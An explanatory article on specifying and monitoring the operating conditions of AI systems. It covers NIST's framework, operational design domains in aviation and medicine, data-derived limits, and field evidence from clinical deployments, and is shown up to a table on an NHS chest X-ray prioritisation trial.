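# Documenting the Operating Conditions of an AI System and Monitoring It Outside Their Limits

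## What operating conditions are, and why a test result depends on them

The operating conditions of an AI system are the circumstances in which it runs: the inputs it receives, the equipment that produces them, the physical environment, the people who use the output, their workplace, and the population whose cases the system handles. Before an organisation uses a system, somebody usually tests it and reports a figure, such as 90% accuracy. That figure depends on the circumstances of the test as well as on the system. The same software can do better or worse with another camera, other patients or busier staff.

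The developer, which builds the system, and the deployer, which puts it to use, usually share this work. A hospital that buys diagnostic software is a deployer. They need to write down the circumstances for which they have evidence, then check that the running system stays within those circumstances and still performs as well as it did in the test. The *AI Risk Management Framework*, released in January 2023 by the US standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this task in general terms. A reader cannot tell what an accuracy figure measures without knowing how the system was tested and on what data. One chapter of the framework, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), advises that an accuracy figure should always come with details of the test method and a clearly defined, realistic test set that is representative of expected use.

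### An invented example: software for chest X-rays

In this invented example, a hospital uses software that flags chest X-rays with suspected pneumonia so that a radiologist looks at them sooner. The developer tested the software on X-rays of standing adults, taken with two models of scanner. The hospital takes 400 chest X-rays a day, of which 20 (5%) show pneumonia.

Two numbers describe how well the software does. Sensitivity is the share of films with pneumonia that the software flags. Specificity is the share of films without pneumonia that it leaves unflagged. In the test both came to 0.90, which on an average day at the hospital gives these counts:

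| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 38 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 342 |

Overall accuracy is (18 + 342) / 400, again 90%. But a program that never flagged anything would be right on 380 of the 400 films, an accuracy of 95%, while missing every case of pneumonia. The example therefore uses sensitivity and specificity. Calculating either requires a label for each film, which is the correct answer the output is scored against. Here the label is the patient's final diagnosis.

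The hospital has set its performance limit, the worst measured performance it will accept, at a sensitivity of 0.85. At this limit, the software flags 17 of the day's 20 cases instead of 18, so it misses one more film a day than it would at the sensitivity measured in the test.

Now suppose that 70% of the pneumonia cases in the test were severe, and that the software flags 96% of severe cases but only 76% of mild ones. The test result follows from that mix:

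0.70 × 0.96 + 0.30 × 0.76 = 0.90

If the hospital opens a walk-in clinic and patients start to arrive earlier in their illness, severe cases may drop to 30% of the total. Then:

0.30 × 0.96 + 0.70 × 0.76 = 0.82

The software hasn't changed and handles each kind of case as well as before, but its overall sensitivity is now below the limit. With these numbers, that happens when severe cases fall below 45% of all pneumonia cases. If a validation report gives the sensitivity of 0.90 without the mix of cases, the hospital lacks the information it needs to anticipate this drop.

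The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common the disease is, even when sensitivity and specificity stay the same. On the day in the table, 18 of 56 flags are correct, about one in three. If only 1% of films showed pneumonia, the same software would produce on average 3.6 correct flags and 39.6 wrong ones, or eleven wrong for each correct one. After a few months of this, radiologists may well stop hurrying to flagged films, and the software would then be of little use, whatever its sensitivity.

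### Validation, stated conditions and related terms

NIST, following the international quality standard ISO 9000, defines validation as confirming with objective evidence that the "requirements for a specific intended use or application have been ...". The developer can therefore validate the X-ray software only for a specific use, in this case flagging pneumonia in standing adults on two scanners, and would need further evidence for anything else.

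The same chapter distinguishes reliability from robustness and defines both in terms of conditions. A reliable item performs as required, without failure, "for a given time interval, under given conditions". Robustness is the ability to maintain performance "under a variety of circumstances". The X-ray software could be highly reliable, scoring a steady 0.90 on standing adults for ten years, but not at all robust if it failed on patients who were lying down.

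A system's stated conditions are the operating conditions that its developer or deployer has recorded as validated for use. A condition limit is a boundary on one circumstance. The hospital's condition limits include a minimum age of 18, an upright posture and a list of two scanner models.

The socio-technical context is harder to express as a number or a list. It covers the people, work routines, institutions and affected population around the system, as far as they change what it does or causes. They are included because, according to NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) of the framework, risks can come from how people use a system, who operates it, its interactions with other AI systems, and the social setting. For example, a radiologist in one hospital may read the unflagged films the same afternoon, while a radiologist in another reads them the next morning. The software's sensitivity is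 the same in both hospitals, but in the second a missed pneumonia can leave the patient untreated overnight.

Engineers call much of this the operational design domain (ODD). The term began in the car industry, where it meant the set of conditions under which an automated driving system should operate safely. Europe's aviation safety agency, EASA, adapted it for AI components in aircraft. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) quotes the agency's definition of the ODD as the operating conditions under which such a component is "specifically designed to function as intended", including restrictions of environment, geography and time of day.

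An ODD can differ from the stated conditions because it depends on the system's design, while they depend on evidence. Suppose the developer designed the X-ray software for all adults, standing or lying down, but collected test films only from those who stood. A patient lying in bed is then inside the ODD but outside the stated conditions. The hospital should go by the stated conditions, because the developer's intention to cover such patients is not evidence that the software works for them.

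Even careful drafting cannot make an ODD complete. Dario and colleagues point out that engineers often turn to machine learning because nobody can write a full specification of the task. For example, nobody can describe in words every shadow on a film that means pneumonia. Age, posture and scanner model are easy to write down, so a list of conditions tends to specify the circumstances around an image and leave most of what is in the image open.

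### What NIST asks for in Measure 2.5

NIST divides its framework into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Each contains numbered outcomes, and a companion Playbook suggests actions for them. Measure 2.5, in the Playbook chapter *Measure*, is the outcome that concerns operating conditions. It begins, "The AI system to be deployed is demonstrated to be valid and reliable," and then calls for a record of "limitations of the generalizability beyond the conditions under which the technology was developed".

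Several of the suggested actions form a sequence. An organisation defines the operating conditions and socio-technical context in which it will validate the system, and sets up a documented process for establishing the limits. It looks for ways to explore the system's limitations, including tests in scenarios that differ from the intended environment. It monitors the running system and decides in advance how to respond to an alert, perhaps with a human review or a warning to users that the system is outside its validity limits. When anyone tries to use the system beyond its validated range, the organisation logs the input and the configuration. Over time, it may modify the system to extend that range.

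NIST wrote the framework as a voluntary resource for organisations of any size and sector. Legal duties to keep such records come from statutes and sector regulators.

The framework is also under revision. In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The suggested actions just described mention none of these. On December 9 NIST (2026) released a draft successor, SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. SI stands for "super intelligence", but US agencies use the term for more ordinary systems. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which regulates banks, applies it to systems for credit decisions, fraud detection and customer service. The draft's emblem still shows the same four functions. NIST plans to update the Playbook only after it has revised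 the framework, so the wording of Measure 2.5 given here is from version 1.0.

### Two meanings of "outside of defined limits"

One suggested action under Measure 2.5, "Monitor operating conditions for system performance outside of defined limits," can be read in two ways. It can mean that the organisation should notice when the system is used outside a condition limit, for instance on a 12-year-old or a third model of scanner, or when results fall below a performance limit, such as the sensitivity of 0.85.

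The Playbook supports both readings. Elsewhere under Measure 2.5, NIST refers to a system operating outside its "defined validity limits" and to attempts to use it beyond its range of validity, and both phrases concern conditions. Under Measure 1.1, however, NIST advises organisations to "define acceptable limits for system performance" and to plan corrections for a system that goes beyond them.

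The difference matters in practice because one limit can be crossed without the other. In the walk-in clinic, every patient was a standing adult and every film came from a listed scanner, so a check on the stated conditions would have passed every film even as sensitivity fell to 0.82. Conversely, if the hospital bought a third scanner whose images were as good as those from the old ones, every film from it would cross a condition limit, but the software might still flag pneumonia as well as before.

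Checking a condition limit is usually quick and needs no label. If the image file carries the patient's age and the scanner model, a few lines of code can hold back a film that falls outside the limits before the software processes it. The check works on a single film, from the first day of use, but it doesn't show whether the output would have been right.

Checking a performance limit requires labels, which may not be available until the final diagnosis, days after the film. It also requires many cases. Suppose the software's sensitivity is still exactly 0.90 and the hospital sees 20 cases of pneumonia a day. By chance alone, the software will miss four or more of them on about 13% of days, for a daily sensitivity of 0.80 or lower. If the hospital raised an alert whenever daily sensitivity fell below 0.85, it would get about four false alarms a month.

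The clinic's change of patients is an example of drift, a change over time in the inputs or in the relation between inputs and correct answers. Much drift is harmless, but it becomes a harmful shift when it pushes performance past the limit. Only measuring performance can show this directly. A deployer therefore needs both kinds of monitoring, and a plan that refers only to "limits" should specify which kind.

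### Three boundaries that do not coincide

Condition limits define the set of cases that a system should handle. This set is easy to confuse with two others. The first is the data on which the developer trained the model; specialists call an input unlike those data out-of-distribution, or OOD. The second is the model scope, the set of inputs on which the model is actually accurate enough. Dario and colleagues credit Guerin and colleagues with the term "model scope".

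People write down the stated conditions and can look them up. The range of the training data depends on the examples it contains, and engineers can only estimate its limits, by comparing new inputs statistically with those examples. Nobody knows the model scope in advance. It becomes clear one case at a time, as labels arrive. The scope is specific to each model, so a retrained version has a different one even if the developer leaves the stated conditions unchanged.

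The X-ray software can be correct outside its stated operating conditions, which set a minimum age of 18. For example, it might correctly flag pneumonia on the X-ray of a tall 17-year-old boy, whose chest looks much like an adult's. One correct flag does not justify lowering the age limit, though a test on several hundred teenagers might.

The next patient is a woman of 50 who stands upright at a listed scanner. She was born with her heart on the right side of her chest, and no film in the training data looks like hers. The stated conditions don't exclude her, because nobody thought to write a condition about the position of the heart. Her film is an unfamiliar input inside the stated conditions, and the software may or may not read it correctly.

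The last patient is a 60-year-old man with a small patch of pneumonia behind the heart. He meets every stated condition, and the training data held many films like his. The software still misses the patch, which puts his film outside the model scope.

Cases like the last one are the reason to be cautious about the popular shortcut of treating an unfamiliar input as a sign of error. Dario and colleagues, drawing on Guerin's work, call detecting OOD inputs at best a rough proxy for detecting actual mistakes, because a model can generalise well to some unfamiliar inputs and fail on some familiar ones. Run-time monitors accept or reject individual inputs or outputs while the system runs. Engineers build them around each of the three boundaries, and a monitor for one boundary can miss cases that fall outside another.

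Dario and colleagues draw the training data wholly inside the ODD in their diagram, because developers generally collect training data to represent an ODD they have already specified. They acknowledge that in theory neither set has to contain the other. Their picture is reasonable for aircraft, where safety authorities recommend that order of work, but it is a less safe assumption for a hospital. A developer who trained the X-ray model on a large archive of old films could easily have included thousands from patients lying in bed, then validated the model only on standing adults. A new bedside film would closely resemble the training data, so a monitor that compares inputs with that data would pass it, even though no one had tested whether the software works on such films.

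## Specifying the technical conditions and their limits

To hold back a bedside film, the hospital needs a written limit on posture and a way to tell from the file whether the patient was standing. Writing such limits begins with the intended use. "Flag suspected pneumonia on chest X-rays of standing adults, so that a radiologist reads those films sooner" already specifies a body part, a disease, a posture and an age group.

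The developer then lists every circumstance that could change how well the software performs. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) sorts such circumstances into three groups, which also work outside aviation. Environmental parameters, such as weather, brightness or blur, lie outside the system. Operational parameters, such as altitude or pitch, describe the system's own state. System health parameters cover whether the system must still work when a part has worn or failed. This last group is easy to forget. For the X-ray software, it would include an ageing detector with dead pixels, which the developer may never have seen if both test scanners were new. Users and workplaces also belong on the list, though few of them can be described by a number.

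Each circumstance needs a parameter that somebody can measure while the system runs. Torens, Gupta and colleagues give the example of a road surface in *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*. An engineer can write "cobblestone" into a specification, but a car may have no sensor that distinguishes cobblestone from concrete. Sometimes a definition helps. "Light rain", for example, can mean a droplet size below one value and a rain rate below another. The woman with her heart on the right side of her chest is a harder case. If no field in the image file records this, the hospital can exclude such patients only by searching their medical records or asking the radiographer to look.

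The ranges come next, and each should be recorded with the reason for it. Torens and colleagues set limits for a drone that detects people on a landing pad: an altitude of 20 to 50 m, a speed of up to 10 m/s, and pitch and roll within 10° of level. Above 50 m people would look too small in the picture, and below 20 m too large. The team had also recorded its training data within these ranges. If somebody later wants to fly at 60 m, what they need to change depends on the reason for the limit. New recordings can extend a limit that comes from the data, but if people cover too few pixels, the drone may need a better camera.

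Some values are acceptable separately but not together. Suppose that the second X-ray scanner stood in a clinic that saw nobody over 75. The developer then has evidence for 80-year-olds and evidence for that scanner, but none for an 80-year-old on that scanner. The list also needs exclusions, for cases that the ranges would otherwise let in, such as patients who have had a lung removed. The hospital's limits now fit into five lines:

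```
include   age >= 18
include   posture = upright
include   scanner in {A, B}
exclude   scanner = B and age > 75
exclude   previous removal of a lung
```

### What the driving standards contribute

The car industry has several standards for lists like this one. The concept of the ODD comes from SAE J3016, in which the engineering society SAE International defines levels of driving automation. Its definition, which Torens and colleagues quote, includes "the requisite presence or absence of certain traffic or roadway characteristics". A condition can therefore require something, such as lane markings, or rule something out.

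A definition leaves open which attributes companies should record. *PAS 1883:2020 Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system* (2020), from the British standards body BSI, sets out a minimum taxonomy, a tree of headings that every description should cover. An international standard, ISO 34503, or *Road Vehicles* (2023), followed, with branches for scenery, environmental conditions and moving elements. Under environmental conditions, its table of contents lists rain and wind, but also particulates, illumination and connectivity, which an engineer might otherwise overlook. In 2025 BSI turned PAS 1883 into a guide to applying the international standard.

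ISO 34503 also sets rules for writing the conditions. People must be able to read them, boundaries must be objective, and a statement can include something, exclude it or make it depend on something else. The five lines for the X-ray software follow the same pattern. The standard does not cover test procedures or monitoring requirements.

OpenODD, from the vehicle-standards association ASAM, makes the description machine-readable. ASAM's *Automotive Industry Insights* explains that PAS 1883 supplied the attributes, ISO 34503 a high-level format, and OpenODD a syntax precise enough for simulation software. ASAM provides a common data model and rules for expressing it in spreadsheets or in YAML, a plain-text format of indented names and values. In an earlier concept paper, ASAM aimed for a format that would let companies count how often a vehicle encounters each condition, measure its performance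 against the ODD, and track how the ODD tightens or expands over time.

Torens and colleagues took a similar approach with their own modelling tool. They exported an ODD as YAML and translated each bound into a trigger for monitoring software. The drone's log files did not match the model's parameters one for one, so somebody had to write a mapping between the two. The hospital would have the same problem if one scanner recorded "erect" in its files and the other left the field empty. It would need a rule for empty fields, and the cautious rule is to treat them as outside the limits.

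A hospital doesn't need a list of junction types, but it can use the same structure to write down its own operating conditions. Neither the taxonomy nor the file format provides evidence for the limits themselves, so a correctly formatted file can contain an age limit that nobody has tested.

### From the aircraft to the AI component

EASA separates the conditions for a whole system from those for the AI inside it. The system has an operational domain (OD), and the AI/ML constituent has an ODD. An AI/ML constituent is a component that contains one or more models and the software that prepares their inputs and processes their outputs. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) quotes an objective under which a company seeking approval should define the constituent's parameters and trace them to the corresponding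 parameters of the system.

The two domains can differ. In an example from Torens and colleagues, an aircraft flies by day and night, but its AI component works only by day. The smaller domain requires less training data and testing, but someone has to notice when it gets dark, which adds to the pilot's workload unless the designers automate the check.

According to EASA, when an input falls outside the component's operational design domain (ODD), the system's other functions should still deliver the intended behaviour. Outside the system's operational domain (OD), the system can no longer deliver that behaviour, so alerts and procedures have to keep the operation safe. EASA adds that these boundaries can be fairly simple to monitor when the inputs are a few numbers or categories, and much harder when they are images or language.

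Kaakai and colleagues also set limits one level lower, for the model itself. In their example, a component assists with take-off at altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 feet. The developer has too little take-off data from below sea level to train on, so the model's domain starts at 0 feet. The component must therefore keep inputs from lower altitudes out of the model and handle them by other means. A developer may also give the model a wider domain than the system needs, for robustness.

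This guidance dates from March 2024. EASA (2026) published a proposed third issue on June 3, 2026, and accepted comments until August 12. The proposal keeps a counterpart of the tracing objective under a new number.

### A specification for landing on a runway

In *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024) specified operating conditions at every level from the whole system down to the images. Their system estimates an aircraft's position during landing from a camera in its nose. The first AI component finds the runway and draws a box around it. The specification starts with six ranges, three for the aircraft's position and three for its attitude, meaning how it is tilted and turned.

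| Parameter | What it measures | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Along-track distance | Distance to the runway along its centreline | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
| Vertical path angle | Slope of the line down to the aiming point | −2.2° to −3.8° |
| Lateral path angle | Deviation to the left or right of the centreline | −4° to 4° |
| Yaw | Direction of the nose relative to the runway | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch | Nose up or down | −8° to 0° |
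| Roll | Tilt to one side | −10° to 10° |

The design work added four more conditions. The runway must have the standard markings, including the "piano", a row of stripes near its start. The aircraft may be within the six ranges for only one runway, because an object detector can hardly determine which of two parallel runways the pilot intends to land on. The runway must be fully visible. The landing must take place in clear daylight without adverse weather.

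The last condition comes from the tool used to make the training images. Labelling enough real photographs would have cost too much, so the team generated images with Google Earth Studio, which could not produce bad weather or realistic night scenes. Cappi and colleagues did not consider this critical and passed the restriction back up to the system level, where it became a limit on when an aircraft may use the system. When the team later added Microsoft Flight Simulator, which can show other weather, it called the restriction obsolete. The tools no longer impose the restriction, but the stated conditions should still exclude fog until somebody has trained and tested the detector on foggy images.

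Dario and colleagues later adopted the specification and checked the public training set, LARD, against it. Only 7,868 of its 12,212 training images, about 64%, lay within the six ranges, and they removed the others before training their own model. They could check only these ranges because the files held no information about weather or lighting. Cappi and colleagues had plotted the training positions and found that they span the whole approach region. A dataset can cover the specified region and still contain thousands of images from outside it, so a developer has to check both for parts of the region with no images and for images outside it.

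### From degrees to pixels

The detector receives only pictures, so each range in degrees or miles has to become a requirement on images. For position and attitude, Cappi and colleagues use standard camera geometry:

p ~ K [R | t] X

Here X is a point on the runway. R and t describe the camera's rotation and position, and convert X into coordinates centred on the camera. K contains the camera's internal properties, mainly its focal length, and projects these coordinates to a pixel p. The sign ~ means "equal up to scale".

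Suppose for simplicity that the wings are level, the aircraft is in line with the runway, and the camera points straight along the nose. The aiming point's angle above the centre of the picture then equals the vertical path angle minus the pitch. With a path angle of −3.8° and a pitch of 0°, the aiming point is 3.8° below the centre. With −2.2° and −8°, it is 5.8° above. If the camera has a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a point at angle a from the centre appears 2,000 × tan a pixels away from it, so the aiming point can appear anywhere from 133 pixels below the centre to 203 pixels above it. The training and test images need to include aiming points throughout that range.

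A runway's size in the image depends on its distance from the camera. At three nautical miles (5,556 m), the same camera shows a runway 45 m wide as 2,000 × 45 / 5,556, or about 16 pixels across. At half a nautical mile, it is 97 pixels wide. The dataset needs runways of all sizes from 16 pixels up to their width at the closest permitted distance. Cappi and colleagues found that LARD has only a few runways that appear large, and warn that this may bias learning for the last part of the approach.

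No such formula exists for weather. Engineers can translate it into ranges of contrast and brightness, but they have to justify the translation. For the content of the picture, Cappi and colleagues propose lists of what a person uses to recognise a runway:

- Primary concepts are essential: the four-sided shape, a clear edge and the main markings.
- Secondary concepts, such as a control tower or tyre marks, help but may be missing.
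- Tertiary concepts, such as the colour of the surrounding fields, should make no difference.
- Quaternary concepts indicate something else altogether. Cars and a central divider mean that the "runway" is a highway.

Such lists can guide data collection. For example, the images should include clean runways if tyre marks are secondary, and fields of different colours if field colour is tertiary. The lists also depend on distance, because nobody can read a runway number from several kilometres away.

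### Combinations that separate ranges let through

Together, the six landing ranges allow combinations of values that do not occur in real landings. Kaakai and colleagues give an example from take-off, where their component accepts speeds from Mach 0 to 0.4 (Mach 1 is the speed of sound) and altitudes up to 15,000 feet. An aircraft at Mach 0 and 15,000 feet satisfies both ranges, but it would be standing on a runway at that altitude, and they note that no airport has a runway that high.

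The landing specification also seems to contain an impossible combination of conditions. Cappi and colleagues measure along-track distance to the aiming point, which lies 300 m beyond the start of the runway. The shortest permitted distance is 0.08 nautical miles (148 m). Taken literally, this puts the aircraft about 150 m past the start of the runway, but another condition requires the whole runway to be visible. *LARD 2.0* (2026), a newer specification, measures from the start of the runway, and its permitted range ends 280 m before that point.

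Impossible combinations mostly waste testing effort. Untested combinations that can occur are more dangerous, and they are easy to miss when the ranges are specified separately. If the test images thoroughly cover the middle 80% of each of the six ranges, anyone who checks the parameters one at a time will see 80% coverage. But all six values lie in the middle in only 0.8⁶, or 26%, of the box's volume. In the remaining 74%, at least one value comes from a poorly tested part of its range.

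One remedy is to make ranges depend on each other. *LARD 2.0* divides the approach into three segments by distance and sets the yaw and roll ranges separately for each. Christensen and colleagues call such relations the ontology of an ODD, and distinguish them from its taxonomy of parameters and ranges. One of their examples is a car's minimum turning radius, which depends on its speed. An expert can write down that relation, but six parameters already form 15 pairs and 20 triples to consider, and some relations depend on processes as complex as the weather. This difficulty is the main reason to derive limits from data.

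### Using data to correct a specification

Kaakai and colleagues classify data by where they fall relative to the written limits. Nominal data lie well inside the limits. In an edge case, one parameter is at its extreme value, and in a corner case, several are. Outliers fall outside the limits. In the take-off example, heavy cargo aircraft often exceed the limit of Mach 0.4. If such outliers appear in operation, the developer has either forgotten to exclude cargo aircraft or set the speed limit too low.

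Two further categories of data are harder to find because they lie inside the limits. An inlier is an erroneous value that falls within them. If a scaling mistake turns 20,000 feet into 2,000, the value looks ordinary, and the model gives an answer suited to the wrong altitude. Novelty data would have counted as outliers if the specification had included one more parameter. For example, the same airspeed corresponds to a lower Mach number in warmer air. A model that receives only Mach number and altitude cannot distinguish a warm day from a cold one, and may respond as if the aircraft were on a different flight. For the X-ray software, the woman with her heart on the right is an example of novelty data.

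Kaakai and colleagues point out that monitoring may never detect novelty data, because engineers who could measure the missing feature would already have made it a parameter. Engineers therefore have to address the problem earlier, when they choose parameters, or later, when they study failures. The paper offers concepts and a worked example but no measurements. The researchers developed the scheme with an aviation standards committee and rely on that committee's consensus to validate it.

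### Building limits from recorded data

Christensen and colleagues construct the boundary itself from data. Their method starts with recorded states that belong to the ODD, each a list of parameter values such as altitude, climb rate and time to the closest approach of another aircraft. It removes duplicates, so that a thousand records of the same state do not count a thousand times. The remaining states are called anchors. Each anchor xᵢ gives a new state x a local affinity between 0 and 1:

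αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ (x − xᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (x − xᵢ))

The affinity is 1 at the anchor and falls with distance, at a rate set by the matrix Σᵢ. The method then combines all N anchors:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) (1 − α₂(x)) … (1 − α_N(x))

If two anchors contribute 0.6 and 0.5 and the rest contribute almost nothing, the total is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80. Several nearby anchors therefore support a state more strongly than one alone would.

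The method sets the widths in Σᵢ automatically. The maximum width is the median distance from an anchor to its nearest neighbour multiplied by √(ln N), which is about 3.7 for 622,110 anchors. Isolated anchors receive smaller widths, so a single stray record adds little to the region. If the developer also has examples of states that must stay outside the region, the method shrinks the widths of the most influential anchors until the affinity at every such example falls below a set cap.

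The method counts a new state x as inside the region if its affinity α(x) is at least a threshold ζ. To set ζ, the developer chooses ε, the share of valid states that the boundary may wrongly exclude, and holds back n of the valid records before building the region. The method then ranks the held-back records by affinity and takes the k-th lowest affinity as ζ, where k is ε(n + 1) rounded down. For example, if ε is 5% and n is 199, k is 10, so ζ is the tenth-lowest affinity.

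This guarantees that a future valid state has at most a 5% chance of being excluded, provided that future states come from the same mix as the held-back ones. In tests on artificial regions with an allowed error rate of 10%, between 9.85% and 10.35% of valid states were wrongly excluded. The guarantee does not limit how often states that should be outside are let in.

### How the method did in aviation

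Christensen and colleagues tested the method on two simplified parts of a collision-avoidance system. One part, which advises pilots to climb or descend, had 622,110 anchors, and the other, which advises them to turn, had 385,925. Because the ODDs were already known, the team could check the method's answers against the correct ones for a million sample states per part.

More than 99% of the states that the method accepted were inside the ODD. If it had accepted every state, that share would have been 79% for the vertical system and 74% for the horizontal one. Recall, the share of valid states that the method accepted, was much lower, at 0.592 for the vertical system and 0.461 for the horizontal one at the threshold for a 10% budget.

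The test results do not contradict the 10% budget, which applies only to states that resemble the recorded ones. The team drew half of its samples evenly from slightly widened parameter ranges, including large areas that no recorded aircraft had visited. A developer who reports "10% wrongly excluded" therefore needs to add that the figure applies to traffic similar to the recorded traffic. Both known ODDs were defined by a single range for each parameter, which an expert's list would have matched perfectly. The test therefore shows how much of an ODD the records can miss, but not that the method beats a good list.

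A second experiment suits the method better. The team removed states with at most 300 feet of vertical separation and at most 8 seconds to the closest approach from the vertical system's data, then checked how often each method wrongly accepted points from that region.

| Method | Share of excluded points wrongly accepted |
|---|---|
| Convex hull | 0.547 |
| Kernel method | 0.042 |
| Kernel method, given examples of the exclusion | 0.0055 |

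A convex hull is the tightest shape without dents or holes that contains all the data, like a rubber band stretched around pins. It accepted more than half of the excluded points because it fills in gaps in the data. The kernel method follows the anchors and leaves most of the gap unfilled. Its best result depends on knowing the exclusion beforehand, and the constraint acts only where the developer has supplied examples.

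The hull is also a weak baseline. On four two-dimensional test shapes, a Gaussian mixture, which is a standard statistical model, distinguished inside from outside slightly better than the kernel method did. On a five-dimensional shape with 1,000 anchors and a fixed threshold of 0.5, the kernel method wrongly accepted 86% of the points outside, so the threshold has to come from held-back data. Christensen and colleagues stress that the same data always produce the same region, whatever order the records arrive in, which matters to a certifier who wants to reproduce a result. They do not claim superior accuracy.

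### Objections to both kinds of limit

The most serious objection to data-derived limits is that a condition can be common in the data and still be unsafe. A region built from flight records shows where aircraft have flown, so a dangerous state that pilots often flew in lies well inside it, and a harmless state that nobody recorded lies outside. Christensen and colleagues concede this. They present the region as one piece of evidence in a wider safety case and leave it to other work to show that the system behaves safely inside it.

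That reply is sound, but accepting it means giving up the idea that data alone can set the stated conditions. A region built from the archive of bedside X-rays, for instance, would include films for which nobody had validated the software. A developer can reduce the problem by using only validation test cases as anchors, provided the software met its performance limit across those cases as a group. The region then at least shows where evidence exists, though it will be smaller because labelled test cases are scarcer than records.

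Ryan and McDermid, in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, raise a different objection, to stating limits in human terms. They argue that people describe the world by fog, road layout and time of day, while a neural network processes arrays of numbers, so conditions that are difficult for a person may not be difficult for the network, and vice versa. They show a picture of street art on a building that an object detector labelled as a bus. No sensible list of weather and road types would have revealed that risk. In their view, more detailed descriptions and more test cases would at best close a few more gaps, and could create false confidence.

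Ryan and McDermid propose starting with the human description, training the model, and then probing it to find where it actually works. Engineers would use the gaps to refine the description and add safeguards. Ryan and McDermid are unsure how feasible this is. Somebody would have to translate the model's internal workings into terms a safety engineer can use, and each retraining could change the answer.

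Cappi and colleagues' lists of concepts are a partial solution. If an explanation tool shows that a detector relies on the colour of the surrounding fields, the engineers have found a fault and can change the training data. This works only for features that people can recognise and name. Monitors that examine the model's internal signals while it runs can catch some of the others. The kernel method is of limited help, because it builds its region from altitudes, speeds and times that people chose. If they left out something that affects the network, the region will leave it out too.

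The human description is still necessary, because a radiographer can act on "standing adults only" but not on a threshold in a network's internal signals.

### Choosing between expert and data-derived limits

Experts should set a limit wherever they can explain why performance changes and the parameter can be measured. They should also set every safety exclusion, regardless of the data. Deriving limits from data is worth the effort when the parameters interact in ways that nobody can write down and there are enough recorded cases in which the system's output has been checked. Where both kinds of limit exist, a case should count as inside the stated conditions only if it satisfies both.

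The expert limits and the data-derived region will differ. A case inside the expert limits but outside the data-derived region, such as the 80-year-old on the second scanner if nobody had written that exclusion, indicates a missing test. The developer can collect such cases and extend the region if the results are good. A case inside the data-derived region but outside the expert limits, such as the bedside film, remains excluded until somebody has validated the software for it.

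Recall as low as 0.46 makes this rule impractical in some settings. The hospital can tolerate it, because a film that the software doesn't process waits in the radiologist's ordinary queue. But a landing system that switched off on half of all valid approaches would be useless, so its developer would have to fill the gaps in the data before enforcing the region in flight.

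## Specifying the people, workplace and population

A film that the X-ray software refuses to process does little harm as long as a radiologist still reads it in the ordinary queue. This condition depends on the hospital's staff, and the five lines of technical limits don't include it. The socio-technical context also includes who takes the film, when the flag appears, what the radiologist does next, how busy the department is, what its managers reward, and how many patients have pneumonia.

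Some of these facts affect the software's accuracy by changing the films it receives, while others affect only how useful its output is. Tests on stored films reveal little about either kind, and few developers do more than such tests. According to HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026), researchers could link only 2.5% of 1,357 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration to registered prospective trials. A hospital will therefore usually have to establish these facts for itself.

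### Google's eye-screening system in Thailand

An early field study shows that many of these conditions can matter at once. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) followed nurses who used a Google system to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. Before that, nurses photographed patients' eyes and emailed the images to an eye specialist, often several weeks' worth at a time. Results typically came back one to two weeks later. *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), an article in MIT Technology Review, says the whole process could take up to ten weeks. Google's system was more than 90% accurate in the laboratory, and in principle it could return a result in under ten minutes.

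*Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes how researchers regularly visited 11 clinics in two provinces over eight months. They watched the nurses work and interviewed them, while a parallel study measured the system's accuracy.

In the clinics, the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Google had trained it on high-quality scans and set a quality threshold to protect its accuracy, but the nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. A patient whose image failed had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease. The system also needed to upload every image, and several clinics had slow internet connections. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic could screen only ten people in its first two hours.

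Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, tested the system on 7,651 patients in the national screening programme and measured an accuracy of 94.7% for vision-threatening disease, so accuracy was not the main problem. Retinal Physician's review, *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, reports that the system rejected between 8% and 39% of images in that study.

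An accuracy figure can leave out cases that go undetected because the software rejected the image. Suppose that 100 patients have the disease, the software rejects the images of 20, and its sensitivity on the other 80 is 0.90. It flags 72 patients and misses 8. If half of the 20 patients with rejected images never go to the other clinic, 10 more cases go undetected, which is more than the software missed.

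Google's team responded by having eye specialists review the rejected images together with the patient's records, so a rejection no longer led automatically to a referral. This spared some patients an unnecessary trip without any change to the model.

The operator's training can also affect the rejection rate. MDedge, a medical news service, reports on another retinal-screening study in which 42.5% of photographs from primary care were ungradable, compared with 14.5% from specialty clinics. Medical assistants took the primary care photographs, while the specialty clinics had a trained photographer. The clinics probably differed in other ways, so training may not explain the whole gap. But the gap is large enough that a developer who tested only on images taken by a trained photographer should list a trained photographer as an operating condition.

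### When the result arrives and what happens next

The closest real counterpart to the invented hospital is a trial of software that moves suspicious chest X-rays to the front of the queue. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, analysed 93,326 X-rays that general practitioners had requested at five National Health Service (NHS) trusts in England. They switched prioritisation on or off at random from day to day.

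| Median time from X-ray to | Prioritisation off | Prioritisation on |
|---|---|---|
| Radiology report | 47 hours | 34 hours |
| CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
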